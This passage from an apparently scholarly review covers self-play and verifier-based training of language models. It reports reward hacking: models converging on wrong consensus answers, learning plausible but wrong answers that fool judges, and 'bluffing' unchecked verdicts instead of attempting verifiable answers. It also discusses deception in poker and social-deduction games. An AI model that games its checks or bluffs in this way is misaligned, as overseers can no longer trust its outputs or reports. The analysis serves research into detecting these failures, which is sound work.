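Suppose the correct output is 7, and ten of the solver's 16 answers are 0 while the other six are 7. Under the self-consistency reward, each 0 earns 0.625 and each 7 earns 0.375, so training makes 0 more common. Once all 16 answers are 0, they all earn 1, so GRPO has no differences in reward to compare and doesn't push the model away from the wrong answer.

Pu and colleagues found that after the solver had settled on a wrong consensus, invalid problems earned higher rewards than valid ones, so low rewards did not limit their influence on training. They attribute this to agreement being easiest to maximise on ambiguous problems. On a clear problem, some attempts will probably reach the correct output and disagree with a stock reply. If a program prints a set whose order changes from run to run, there is no single output to work out, so fewer attempts are likely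 to differ from the stock reply. In the ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's reward came close to 1 within about 200 steps while its accuracy fell to almost 0.

Solvers with a grounded reward failed in a different way. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random hashing, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. No solver could reliably predict the recorded output, so solvers could learn little from the reward. The proposer's reward may have encouraged this. The paper gives it as 1 minus the solver's success rate, without Absolute Zero's rule that a problem nobody solves earns nothing, so an unpredictable program would earn the most.

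The small language can't produce ambiguous outputs, so its interpreter already prevents much of what the gate is meant to catch. That is why the ungated runs with a grounded solver did not collapse there, though they didn't clearly learn either. With 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so their scores of 0.50 and 0.58 are both close to the starting 0.53. Even the gated runs' gains are only about two standard errors. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much harder to attribute to chance.

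Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate was enough to keep training stable under every reward they tested, and that no reward was enough without it. The second conclusion holds for Python but not for the small language, where a grounded reward prevented collapse without an explicit gate.

They also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Among the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the one with a grounded proposer collapsed faster. They attribute this to the grounded proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. The solver's reward doesn't depend on the true output, so its answers can converge on a wrong one.

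This is plausible, but it seems to conflict with the claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. Both might be true at different stages of training, but no experiment tests them separately. The comparison also appears to rest on one run of each kind. On the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18.

### A gate that leaks

In practice, a filter is more likely to be imperfect than absent, so Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of failing programs through. They ran this experiment with the self-consistency reward and an ungrounded proposer.

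With a 5% leak, the solver's reward exceeded its true accuracy on training problems by 0.44, compared with 0.16 under a strict gate. Accuracy on test problems hardly changed, falling from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

This collapse did not show in the average score on a broader mix of test problems. At 40%, the model scored 0.329 on the mix, slightly above its 0.313 before training, even though it had lost the skill it was practising. The gap on training problems was an earlier sign of the collapse, but measuring it requires the true outputs.

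In another test, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. At step 500 this model scored 0.481, while one trained with a strict gate throughout scored 0.686. This gap is surprising because the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Either late leaks do more damage or results vary a lot between runs, and the paper doesn't report enough repeated runs to tell which.

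Even with a strict gate, learning eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. The researchers attribute the stall to the proposer's limited ability to write new problems of suitable difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

The self-consistency reward measures whether a model's answers agree. Developers can also ask the model directly whether an answer is right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied self-play in which one model both writes answers and judges them.

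For each grade-school maths problem, the model wrote four answers and scored them without a reference answer. Training then taught it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. A program separately audited the final answers against an answer key that was not used in training or judging.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, two rounds of training and 1,319 test problems. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, more than three quarters of the answers it accepted after training were wrong.

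Zhou derives a limit on this gap. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is then $p(1-m) + (1-p)f$, and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-p)f - pm \le 1 - p$$

The inequality holds because *f* can't exceed 1 and *pm* can't be negative. Only wrong answers can inflate the pass rate, so the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. At an accuracy of 0.20, the limit is 0.80, and the measured gap was 0.735.

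In this form the bound follows from arithmetic, so no measurement could contradict it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A version that uses the model's accuracy before training could be false if training made the model less accurate. How close the gap came to the limit is the more informative result.

The size of the gap depended strongly on the set-up. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason normally on a related set of maths problems, its accuracy started at 0.836, and the gap after training was only 0.086 in a single run. On TruthfulQA, where the model was already right 89% of the time, the judge was slightly stricter than the answer key. The large gap is therefore mainly a warning about problems that a model usually gets wrong.

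### The cause of the inflated pass rate

Zhou repeated the training but rewarded answers that matched the answer key instead of answers that the judge passed. Over three runs, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's inflation hardly changed. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate in this comparison had risen by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. So the inflation was caused by the judge's verdicts, not the training method.

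Training also made wrong answers more likely to pass the original, untrained judge. Zhou had this judge grade answers to 128 questions from before and after training. Over three runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but contained faulty arithmetic.

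These answers also misled judges that were not used in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted, for one of the three runs on the full test set. The panel accepts an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all do.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
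| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% |

This was the panel's best run. Averaged over all three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. The errors therefore exploited something the judges had in common, though they affected the Llama judge much less than the others.

In a separate set of three runs on the 128 questions, using the panel as the training reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. The acceptance rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. If all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, a model that learns to write answers three of them accept will probably also write answers a fourth accepts.

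### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on the 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted the candidate answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could see the candidate answer throughout. Its acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2%, about one answer in a set of this size.

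A judge whose answer doesn't depend on the candidate answer accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it has room to reason, so an independent judge should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The earlier rate of 71.9% was far above that limit, which suggests that the candidate answer had influenced the judge's supposedly independent check.

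Zhou attributes the drop to the order of the steps. But the new procedure also replaced the judge's own score with a strict comparison of answers, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the order alone.

Completely hiding the candidate from the judge worked about as well, and Zhou used that version as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the better reward prevented the inflation without making the model more skilled.

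This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. The pairing here was unusually favourable. The judge was right over 90% of the time, while the model it was judging was right 20% of the time because its format suppressed reasoning. Zhou also tested the remedy on programming problems by having a judge choose among 16 candidate programs. Solving the problem first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The comparison also requires final answers that a program can match, which essays and research plans don't have.

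Inflation doesn't occur in every run either. When Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. One author did the core experiments, which cover grade-school maths. An independent group could usefully repeat them on problems that the models find hard, with the models reasoning normally.

### Naturally flawed tests

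The gates and judges in these experiments were deliberately weak. In ordinary training on code, the check is usually weak because it has too few tests, so it accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of tests that developers actually use. The study used a fixed set of problems and no proposer.

The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises, using either the original tests or the added ones as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the data, and set 1.5 percentage points as the largest acceptable drop.

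Models trained on the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward than models trained on the added tests, mostly for programs that the added tests would reject. Yet on 292 new problems, the models trained on the added tests scored only 0.2 points higher. The upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, half the allowed margin.

The result is only somewhat reassuring. Both groups of models improved by less than 3 points on either set of new problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be about a third of the benefit of training. Models that learn little in a short run also have limited opportunity to pick up bad habits.

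Zhang could predict before training which exercises would produce false positives. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded. On exercises that the audit had flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

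The added tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main model and confirmed 48% as actually wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). Many of the rest were acceptable programs that a faulty test had rejected, or programs that hit time limits. This part of the analysis was exploratory. The estimate began at 69% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

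### Why correctness did not collapse

In Moya and colleagues' 12-digit experiment, correctness collapsed because one shortcut passed the check on every prompt. The false positives in Zhang's study were much more varied. On the exercise where they persisted longest, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A mistake that passes on one exercise rarely helps with the next, so the model had no general shortcut to learn.

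The share of false positives among rewarded programs also didn't grow. It stayed flat in two of the three models Zhang tested and fell slightly in the third. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes rather than creating new ones. Zhou found a similar effect without any training. When a judge picked the program it rated highest from 16 candidates, its approval rate rose far above the true success rate, because the candidates already included plausible wrong programs.

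Zhang then ran two of the models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The test was sensitive enough to make this result fairly convincing for one model, but for the other it would have missed a rise of about four points more than half the time.

These results limit what one can infer from the collapses that Pu and Zhou report. A check can reward many wrong answers and do little measurable damage if those answers share no pattern. But Zhang also cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which systematic false positives led to outcomes ranging from early plateaus to complete collapse. In those experiments, the pattern of the errors mattered more than their overall rate.

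### When bluffing pays better than trying

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a task in which a model can take a shortcut on every problem. The model has to decide whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the answer "correct" is always rewarded without being checked, even when the program is buggy.

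Let *b* be the payment for the unchecked answer and *r* the payment for a valid counterexample. If the model's counterexamples are valid with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One code model found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, and a bluff earned a reward of 0.3. The reward for a valid counterexample would then have to exceed about 0.41 for an attempt to earn more than a bluff on average.

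The experiments tested this prediction in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Two conditions used code, and four used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given rules. The seventh used maths problems, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". A run counted as collapsed if the model gave the honest kind of answer on at most 20% of the problems where it could bluff, and as surviving if it did so on at least 60%. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 collapsed, but some just below 1 survived.

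Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the untrained model's rate of valid attempts. Both rewards therefore had the same average at the start, but only the checker rewarded better attempts more. With a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic task, all four runs with the checker ended 68% to 85% honest after 160 steps, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

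The checker helped because it trained the model to make better attempts. Over those runs, the share of valid attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the ratio above 1. The race in the title is whether honest attempts become good enough to be worthwhile before bluffing replaces them. The researchers also built a mathematical model of this race. Before running three new pairs of runs on a harder logic task, they recorded the model's predictions that the checked runs would probably not recover and that the lottery runs would do worse. Both predictions were correct.

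### Shared verdicts and overpayment

The simple ratio leaves out the correct programs. On these, "correct" is the right answer, so training rightly makes it more common, and the change spills over to buggy programs. Adding this pull gives a stricter condition for a training step to increase honesty:

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate of honest attempts, with more weight on problems where the model still gives both verdicts. *κ* is the relative pull from problems on which the unchecked answer is right. It is large at first and shrinks as the model settles on a verdict for those problems, so a run can get much worse before it gets better. At a ratio of 1.25, the two code models' honesty fell to 0% and 7% before rising again, and a developer who stopped the run early would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

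Spillover can also work in the other direction, with a larger reward for verified answers making a model claim bugs that aren't there. At a ratio of 3, the code models caught most buggy programs but accepted only 45% and 52% of correct ones after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they accepted nearly as many correct programs as before, or slightly more.

The researchers suggest starting with a generous reward and reducing it once attempts have improved. On the harder logic task, they first trained the model with a reward given only for valid proofs. In three runs, the model then stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level that had reduced its honesty to between 4% and 15% without this initial training.

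A probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still separate true from false statements using the collapsed models' internal values, although the models' answers no longer did. This supports calling the behavior "bluffing", since the models had not lost the ability to tell the two apart. This evidence covers only the easier logic task.

The study supports Moya and colleagues' argument that a reward with false positives can make correctness fall, and it adds a way to estimate the risk before training. It also suggests that Zhang's reassuring result may not hold where one reply passes on every problem. The study didn't test another possible risk in self-play. A proposer rewarded more for harder problems lowers the solver's success rate, which could push the ratio below 1 and make bluffing the choice with the higher reward.

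### Cause, scale and missing combinations

These studies change one part of training at a time, so they can support causal claims that training reports can't. The strongest evidence comes from comparisons with close controls and several runs, such as Zhou's, which replaced the judge with an answer key, and Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs. The contrast between about 0.7 and below 0.01 on Python is too large and consistent to dismiss, but their claims about which proposer speeds up collapse and how large a leak is safe need repeated runs. Most of the thresholds in *Honesty Is a Race* also depend on one run at each end, and identical settings sometimes gave different outcomes near the threshold.

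The trained models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and training was short, from tens to several hundred steps. Larger models could narrow or widen the gap between pass rate and accuracy. They get more problems right, which leaves less room for a gap. But if training mainly selects mistakes that a model already makes, a larger model that tries a wider range of solutions may produce more shortcuts to select. Long tasks with tools and files would add shortcuts that a short Python exercise doesn't allow.

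No study here combines a proposer with tests that are flawed in ordinary ways. Zhang's exercises were fixed, so training couldn't produce more of the badly tested ones. A proposer could raise or lower their share. Weak tests let more of the solver's programs pass, which makes a problem look easy, so a proposer rewarded for hard problems would get less reward for proposing it. Tests that wrongly reject correct programs would have the opposite effect. Repeating Zhang's comparison with a proposer writing the exercises would show which effect is stronger.

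## Training studies in language games

In a language game, the rules decide who won, so training needs neither an answer key nor a judge. This avoids the weak tests and unreliable judges that caused trouble in the controlled experiments. But a model can win by reasoning well, by using a rule of thumb that works only in that game, or by misleading the other player, and the result looks the same in each case.

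### Adversarial Taboo

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a method called SPAG to train models on a word game, Adversarial Taboo. One player, the attacker, knows a secret word and tries to get the other player, the defender, to say it. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but can't say the word itself. The defender tries to work out the word without using it in conversation, and may announce one guess. The defender wins if the guess is correct and loses if it is wrong. The game is a draw if nobody has won after a fixed number of turns, which was five in the self-play games.

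A program decides the result by listing forms of the secret word, such as plurals and tenses, and searching the messages for them. Even this simple check has borderline cases. In one printed game, the secret word was "vaccine" and the defender said "vaccination", but the game continued and the defender won.

The attacker's total reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the defender receives the opposite. The researchers divide this total among the turns, giving each turn 0.8 times the weight of the one after it. If the attacker wins in three turns, its last message gets about 41% of the credit, the one before it 33% and the first 26%. These shares depend only on the order of the messages, so a pointless opening question still gets credit if the attacker wins.

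The open models could not reliably follow the rules, so the researchers first trained them to imitate the winning side in games that GPT-4 had played against itself, with up to 30,000 secret words. Each model then played against a copy of itself with 50,000 words and trained on the results. The researchers repeated this self-play stage three times. They trained only on the winner's messages, because penalizing the loser's could make training unstable and damage the model's general language ability. They also mixed in ordinary examples of instructions and responses to preserve that ability.

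The table shows each model's average score (a geometric mean) on eight benchmarks, most of which test reasoning.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then ordinary instruction data | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Self-play, first round | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Self-play, second round | 52.19 | 56.52 |
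| Self-play, third round | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The third row is the fairest comparison for self-play because the self-play rounds also used instruction data. Compared with that row, self-play accounts for about 1.4 points of LLaMA's 3.4-point gain and 0.9 points of Baichuan's 2.5-point gain. These gains are small, but both models improved in every round. Baichuan's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 59.00 to 57.75.

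Cheng and colleagues argue that competition matters, because self-play on two cooperative guessing games did not help in the same way. LLaMA averaged 47.79 after self-play on Twenty Questions and 48.78 after Guess My City, both below its starting score. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because imitating games of Twenty Questions had already lowered the average to 46.43, and self-play recovered some of that loss. Guess My City also covers a much narrower range of topics than a list of 50,000 words.

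In one of the printed games, the secret word was "momentum". The attacker asked what property keeps a moving ball going in the same direction, and the defender lost by answering directly that it was momentum. In another, the attacker described a black-and-white animal native to China. The defender twice said it wasn't sure and asked for more clues, then correctly guessed "panda" and won. The model may have been unsure, or it may have learned to hold back, and the program that decides the winner can't distinguish between these cases.

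The model in both games had only imitated GPT-4, so self-play didn't cause this behavior, but it would reinforce the behavior whenever the defender won. The researchers say they do not know whether their models learned to cheat or bluff, and they urge developers to check models trained this way as thoroughly as possible.

### SPIRAL

SPAG collected a large batch of games and then trained on it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, instead updated the model continuously, so that its opponent improved along with it. They used three games:

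- **Tic-tac-toe.** Both players see the whole board.
- **Kuhn poker.** This is a tiny form of poker with three cards, in which each player sees only their own card.
- **Simple Negotiation.** The players trade resources that they may value differently.

One model plays both sides. On each turn it writes reasoning and then a move. The reward is 1, 0 or −1 and depends only on the final result.

The two sides of a game often have unequal chances. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, so a win from that position is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of results, $b_{G,p}$, for each game *G* and role *p*. After a game with result $R_p$, they update the average and subtract it from the result:

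$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

The setting *α* controls how slowly the average changes, and *A* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the player's responses. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%. Its average result is 0.2, so a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. For the second player, whose average is −0.2, a win counts as 1.2 and a loss as −0.8.

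Without these separate averages, the model's reasoning text gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until some responses contained little besides a move. Its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Liu and colleagues call this failure "thinking collapse". With the averages, the model's responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40% to 47%. The collapse is a useful warning about outcome rewards, because rewarding only the result of a poker game does not require the model to explain its bets.

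The main results compare self-play on all three games with imitation of 25,000 games played by a larger model. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
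| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

An improvement of 10 points is striking because none of the training games involved benchmark problems. But the large gains all come from base models, which have not learned to follow instructions, while the other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer in a usable way rather than to reason.

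The game results support the same conclusion. The base model won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, which was not among the training games, against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training only on tic-tac-toe, it won 97.6%. A model can learn very little about dice from tic-tac-toe, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model also won 97.6%. Across six games, the model trained on all three training games won 59.5% on average, compared with 57.6% for the instruction-tuned model.

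Practice in responding can't be the whole explanation, though. When Liu and colleagues trained the model against an opponent that moved at random, performance collapsed. Training against fixed language models helped, but less than self-play did.

SPIRAL interprets its fixed-opponent results as a sign that the model learned to exploit one opponent. That model's win rate against a version of Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model won only 51% to 52% of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. These win rates don't establish much, and the benchmark scores are better evidence. A model that was improving in general would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and a rate near 50% against a recent copy could mean steady improvement or none.

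### When the two roles cancel out

Separate averages for the two roles help keep training stable. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that one way of combining the roles removes the learning signal completely (*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*).

In one setup, a model writes several answers to a game, each containing a strategy for both players. The trainer scores answer $y_k$ once as the row player, with reward $r_k$, and once as the column player, with reward $-r_k$. GRPO then compares all these rewards in one group.

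Every reward in the group has an exact opposite, so the group's average is always zero. GRPO then divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, *σ*. Since the same text appears in both roles, its two contributions to the update are

$$\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_k) + \frac{-r_k}{\sigma}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_k) = 0$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that makes the answer more likely. One role's update moves the model towards the answer and the other's moves it away by the same amount, so the two cancel in every batch, not just on average. If training also penalizes drift from the starting model, the parameters may still change, but the change does not reflect how well the model played.

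Nie and colleagues' proof covers a narrow case. It doesn't apply to SPIRAL, where the two players write different messages in response to different situations, so their updates don't act on the same text. The proof also excludes setups with separate copies of the model for the two players. It is a reason to implement self-play in zero-sum games carefully, but it doesn't show that such training can't work.

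In their alternative, the model proposes a strategy for each player instead of competing, and its reward rises as the strategies' combined exploitability falls. This is still an outcome check, because it ignores how the model arrived at the strategies, but it is much more demanding than a win against one opponent. It also requires a complete table of payoffs, which a conversation doesn't provide.

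### Does winning show good reasoning?

Nie and colleagues also found that success at famous games is weak evidence of strategic reasoning. Their starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave perfect answers for textbook games, which probably appeared many times in its training data. On unnamed games with random payoffs, it found a good strategy for 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. The model had four attempts at each game, and an answer counted as good if its exploitability was below 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success on the smallest games to 10%.

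Training on random games with two or three options taught skills that carried over to games with five. Imitating a solver's answers raised success on five-option games to 61%. The exploitability reward, which tests a strategy against every reply, averaged 37%, but its three runs ended at 58%, 40% and 14%. With only one attempt per game, imitation scored 33% and the exploitability reward 21%. This reward can therefore teach a model to find decent strategies, though not very reliably.

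Liu and colleagues argue that their games teach general habits of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to label three such habits in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to maths problems. Late in training, 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions divided a problem into cases. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but 28% of maths solutions. Pattern recognition appeared in 35% of games and 45% of maths solutions.

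These labels record whether a habit is present, not whether the model uses it correctly, and some of the printed examples contain mistakes. One maths problem asks for the average of A + BC + DEF over all orderings of six numbers. The model multiplies the average of B by the average of C to get the average of BC. This is wrong unless all six numbers are equal, because B and C are different members of the same list and so are not independent. Liu and colleagues present the solution as an example of expected-value reasoning carrying over to mathematics.

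Another example tests *n* = 0 to 5 to find whole-number solutions to an equation. It finds solutions at *n* = 3 and *n* = 5, but the printed text does not rule out larger values of *n*. In a poker example, the model infers from its opponent's kings in both earlier rounds that the opponent probably has strong cards or bluffs often. If the cards are dealt afresh each round, the earlier kings don't help predict the next card.

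### Scoring the reasoning as well as the result

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the objection that rewarding wins reinforces game-specific rules of thumb as well as useful reasoning. A poker player may fold because a bet "usually indicates strength", or may list the possible cases and compare their expected payoffs. Either approach can lead to a win, but only the second is likely to help with a maths problem.

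They keep SPIRAL's games and add two scores from GPT-4 for the reasoning in each game. The score *φ* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning uses general concepts, a clear structure and explicit principles. The score *ψ* runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. If *A* is the usual game-based signal, training uses

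$$A_{\text{mod}} = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

A win worth 0.8 keeps its full weight if *φ* is 1 and adds nothing to the first term if *φ* is 0. Losses are multiplied by *φ* too, so if a loss counts as −1.2, a player who reasoned in general terms takes the full penalty, while a player who relied entirely on poker lore takes none, apart from any effect of *ψ*. The formula therefore reduces the influence of game-specific reasoning for both wins and losses, and doesn't discourage such reasoning when it fails.

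Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and also reran SPIRAL with its official code. The figures below are averages of their scores on the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used.

| Training | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.1 |
| SPIRAL, rerun | 37.5 |
| Stratagem with *φ* only | 40.8 |
| Stratagem with *φ* and *ψ* | 43.3 |

Within this set of runs, each score seems to help. But SPIRAL did much worse in them than in its developers' own tests, where the same starting model rose from 34.0 to 44.5. In the rerun, it did not improve on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and fell from 50% to 45% on another, AMC 2023. The two teams also measured different starting scores, such as 65.8% and 73.4% on the MATH500 benchmark, so their evaluation methods probably differed. Even so, Stratagem's advantage depends heavily on which SPIRAL result it is compared with.

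Some of the individual gains are also less impressive than they sound. Stratagem doubled the AIME 2024 score from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers to six. The researchers tried five weights for *ψ* on these same benchmarks, and 0.2 did best overall. If they chose 0.2 for that reason, the scores are slightly inflated.

Feng and colleagues checked whether *φ* and *ψ* were specific to GPT-4 by having two other models score about 200 games, and found substantial agreement. Five human raters also judged Stratagem's reasoning to be more abstract than SPIRAL's, with averages of 4.06 and 3.24 out of 5. These results support the claim that the scores measure something other raters can recognize, but they don't establish that the reasoning was correct. GPT-4's instructions for scoring abstraction don't include correctness as a criterion.

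A printed hand of Kuhn poker shows why that matters. Each player puts in one chip at the start, and a bet costs one more. The trained model holds the lowest card and compares folding, with "0 expected loss", to calling, with a risk of two chips. It counts the first chip as part of the loss from calling but not from folding. A consistent comparison would be one chip against two, or zero against one. Folding is still the right move, and the researchers label the passage a formal calculation of expected value. A model trained on such scores could learn the vocabulary of careful reasoning faster than the reasoning itself, much as Zhou's models learned to write wrong answers that looked right.

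### Social deduction

In social deduction games, players have secret roles and try to identify or mislead one another through discussion and votes. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first tested whether wins and losses alone could teach these skills. They trained one player at a time in six games, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. The other players were fixed language models, so this part of the study did not use self-play, but it tested the same kind of reward.

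The results were erratic. In Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out hidden wolves, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions, the average reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39. One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of Werewolf, ended about where it began. Secret Hitler had the best result, finishing at about 0.63, but its average over the whole run was 0.61, so even there the improvement may have been small.

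Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward, which depends only on whether the player's side wins. A player can make good accusations and lose because its teammates vote badly, or play carelessly and win because the other side makes a mistake. A win or loss at the end of a long discussion is therefore weak evidence of which messages helped.

The exception was the Assassin, a role with an unusually direct path to victory. In Avalon, the evil team can still win after failing at the missions if the Assassin, one of its members, correctly identifies a good player called Merlin. When the researchers trained the model only as the Assassin, its reward rose clearly while its messages became much shorter. It often gave brief agreement during the discussions and missions and focused on the final guess. This strategy is legal and effective but narrow, and someone who used this training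 to teach a model group discussion would have taught it to say very little.

The researchers then rewarded specific skills. To train what they call social reading, they had the model predict other players' secret roles, and a program compared the predictions with the actual roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. To train social influence, they based the reward on whether other players changed their votes in the intended direction. In a task where a message had to sway a vote on a proposed team, success rates rose by 11 to 21 percentage points across five models.

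In Werewolf, a persuasive good-side player who misreads the others can hurt their own side by leading the village to vote out an innocent person. In a separate test without any training, the researchers instructed good-side players to plan their influence on others, and Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. Adding instructions to keep track of likely roles raised it to 34%.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained every player on one side of a game, using rewards for reading and influence. They tracked wins but did not use them as the main reward. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf and from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player version. The nine-player model won 72% to 96% of its games against nine different opponents.

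These improvements are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward. The earlier experiments trained one player, who had to cooperate with untrained teammates, whereas the later ones trained the whole team. A matching experiment would train the whole team on wins and losses alone. The detailed rewards also depend on information that ordinary tasks lack. The simulator stores every secret role, so it can check a player's suspicions directly.

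The quality of play improved less than the win rate. In blind ratings of complete games, the overall score rose from 1.43 to 2.52 out of 5 and strategic correctness from 1.21 to 2.38. The trained players still repeated accusations and changed suspects abruptly. The paper describes the raters as invited people, but it includes a check for overlap between an evaluator and one of the opponent models, Qwen3.7-Plus. This suggests a language model may have supplied some of the ratings. One of the training curves is labeled a placeholder for an unfinished run, so the paper's results are best treated as preliminary.

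### Does the game change what is acceptable?

So far the concern has been whether a winning model reasons well. Another concern is that a model may reason well about how to mislead someone, which some games require.

Kuhn poker shows this exactly. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. Suppose the first player holds the queen and doesn't bet. The second player then holds the king or the jack with equal probability, and bets with every king and with a share *β* of jacks. If the first player folds, they lose one chip. If they call, they lose two chips to a king and win two from a jack. Folding and calling are equally good when

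$$\frac{2\beta - 2}{1 + \beta} = -1$$

which gives *β* = 1/3. If the second player bluffs less often, the first can safely fold the queen every time, and if the second bluffs more often, the first should always call. At equilibrium, then, the second player bets a third of the jacks, even though a jack can't win if the opponent calls. A player that never bluffed would be exploitable. The guarantee for zero-sum games therefore recommends deception here.

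Few people would object to bluffing in poker, because all the players have agreed to it. The 2025 paper on MaKTO, a system for playing Werewolf, likewise distinguishes bluffing inside a game from deception outside it. On this view, bluffing is acceptable because the rules permit it, the other players expect it and the consequences end with the game.

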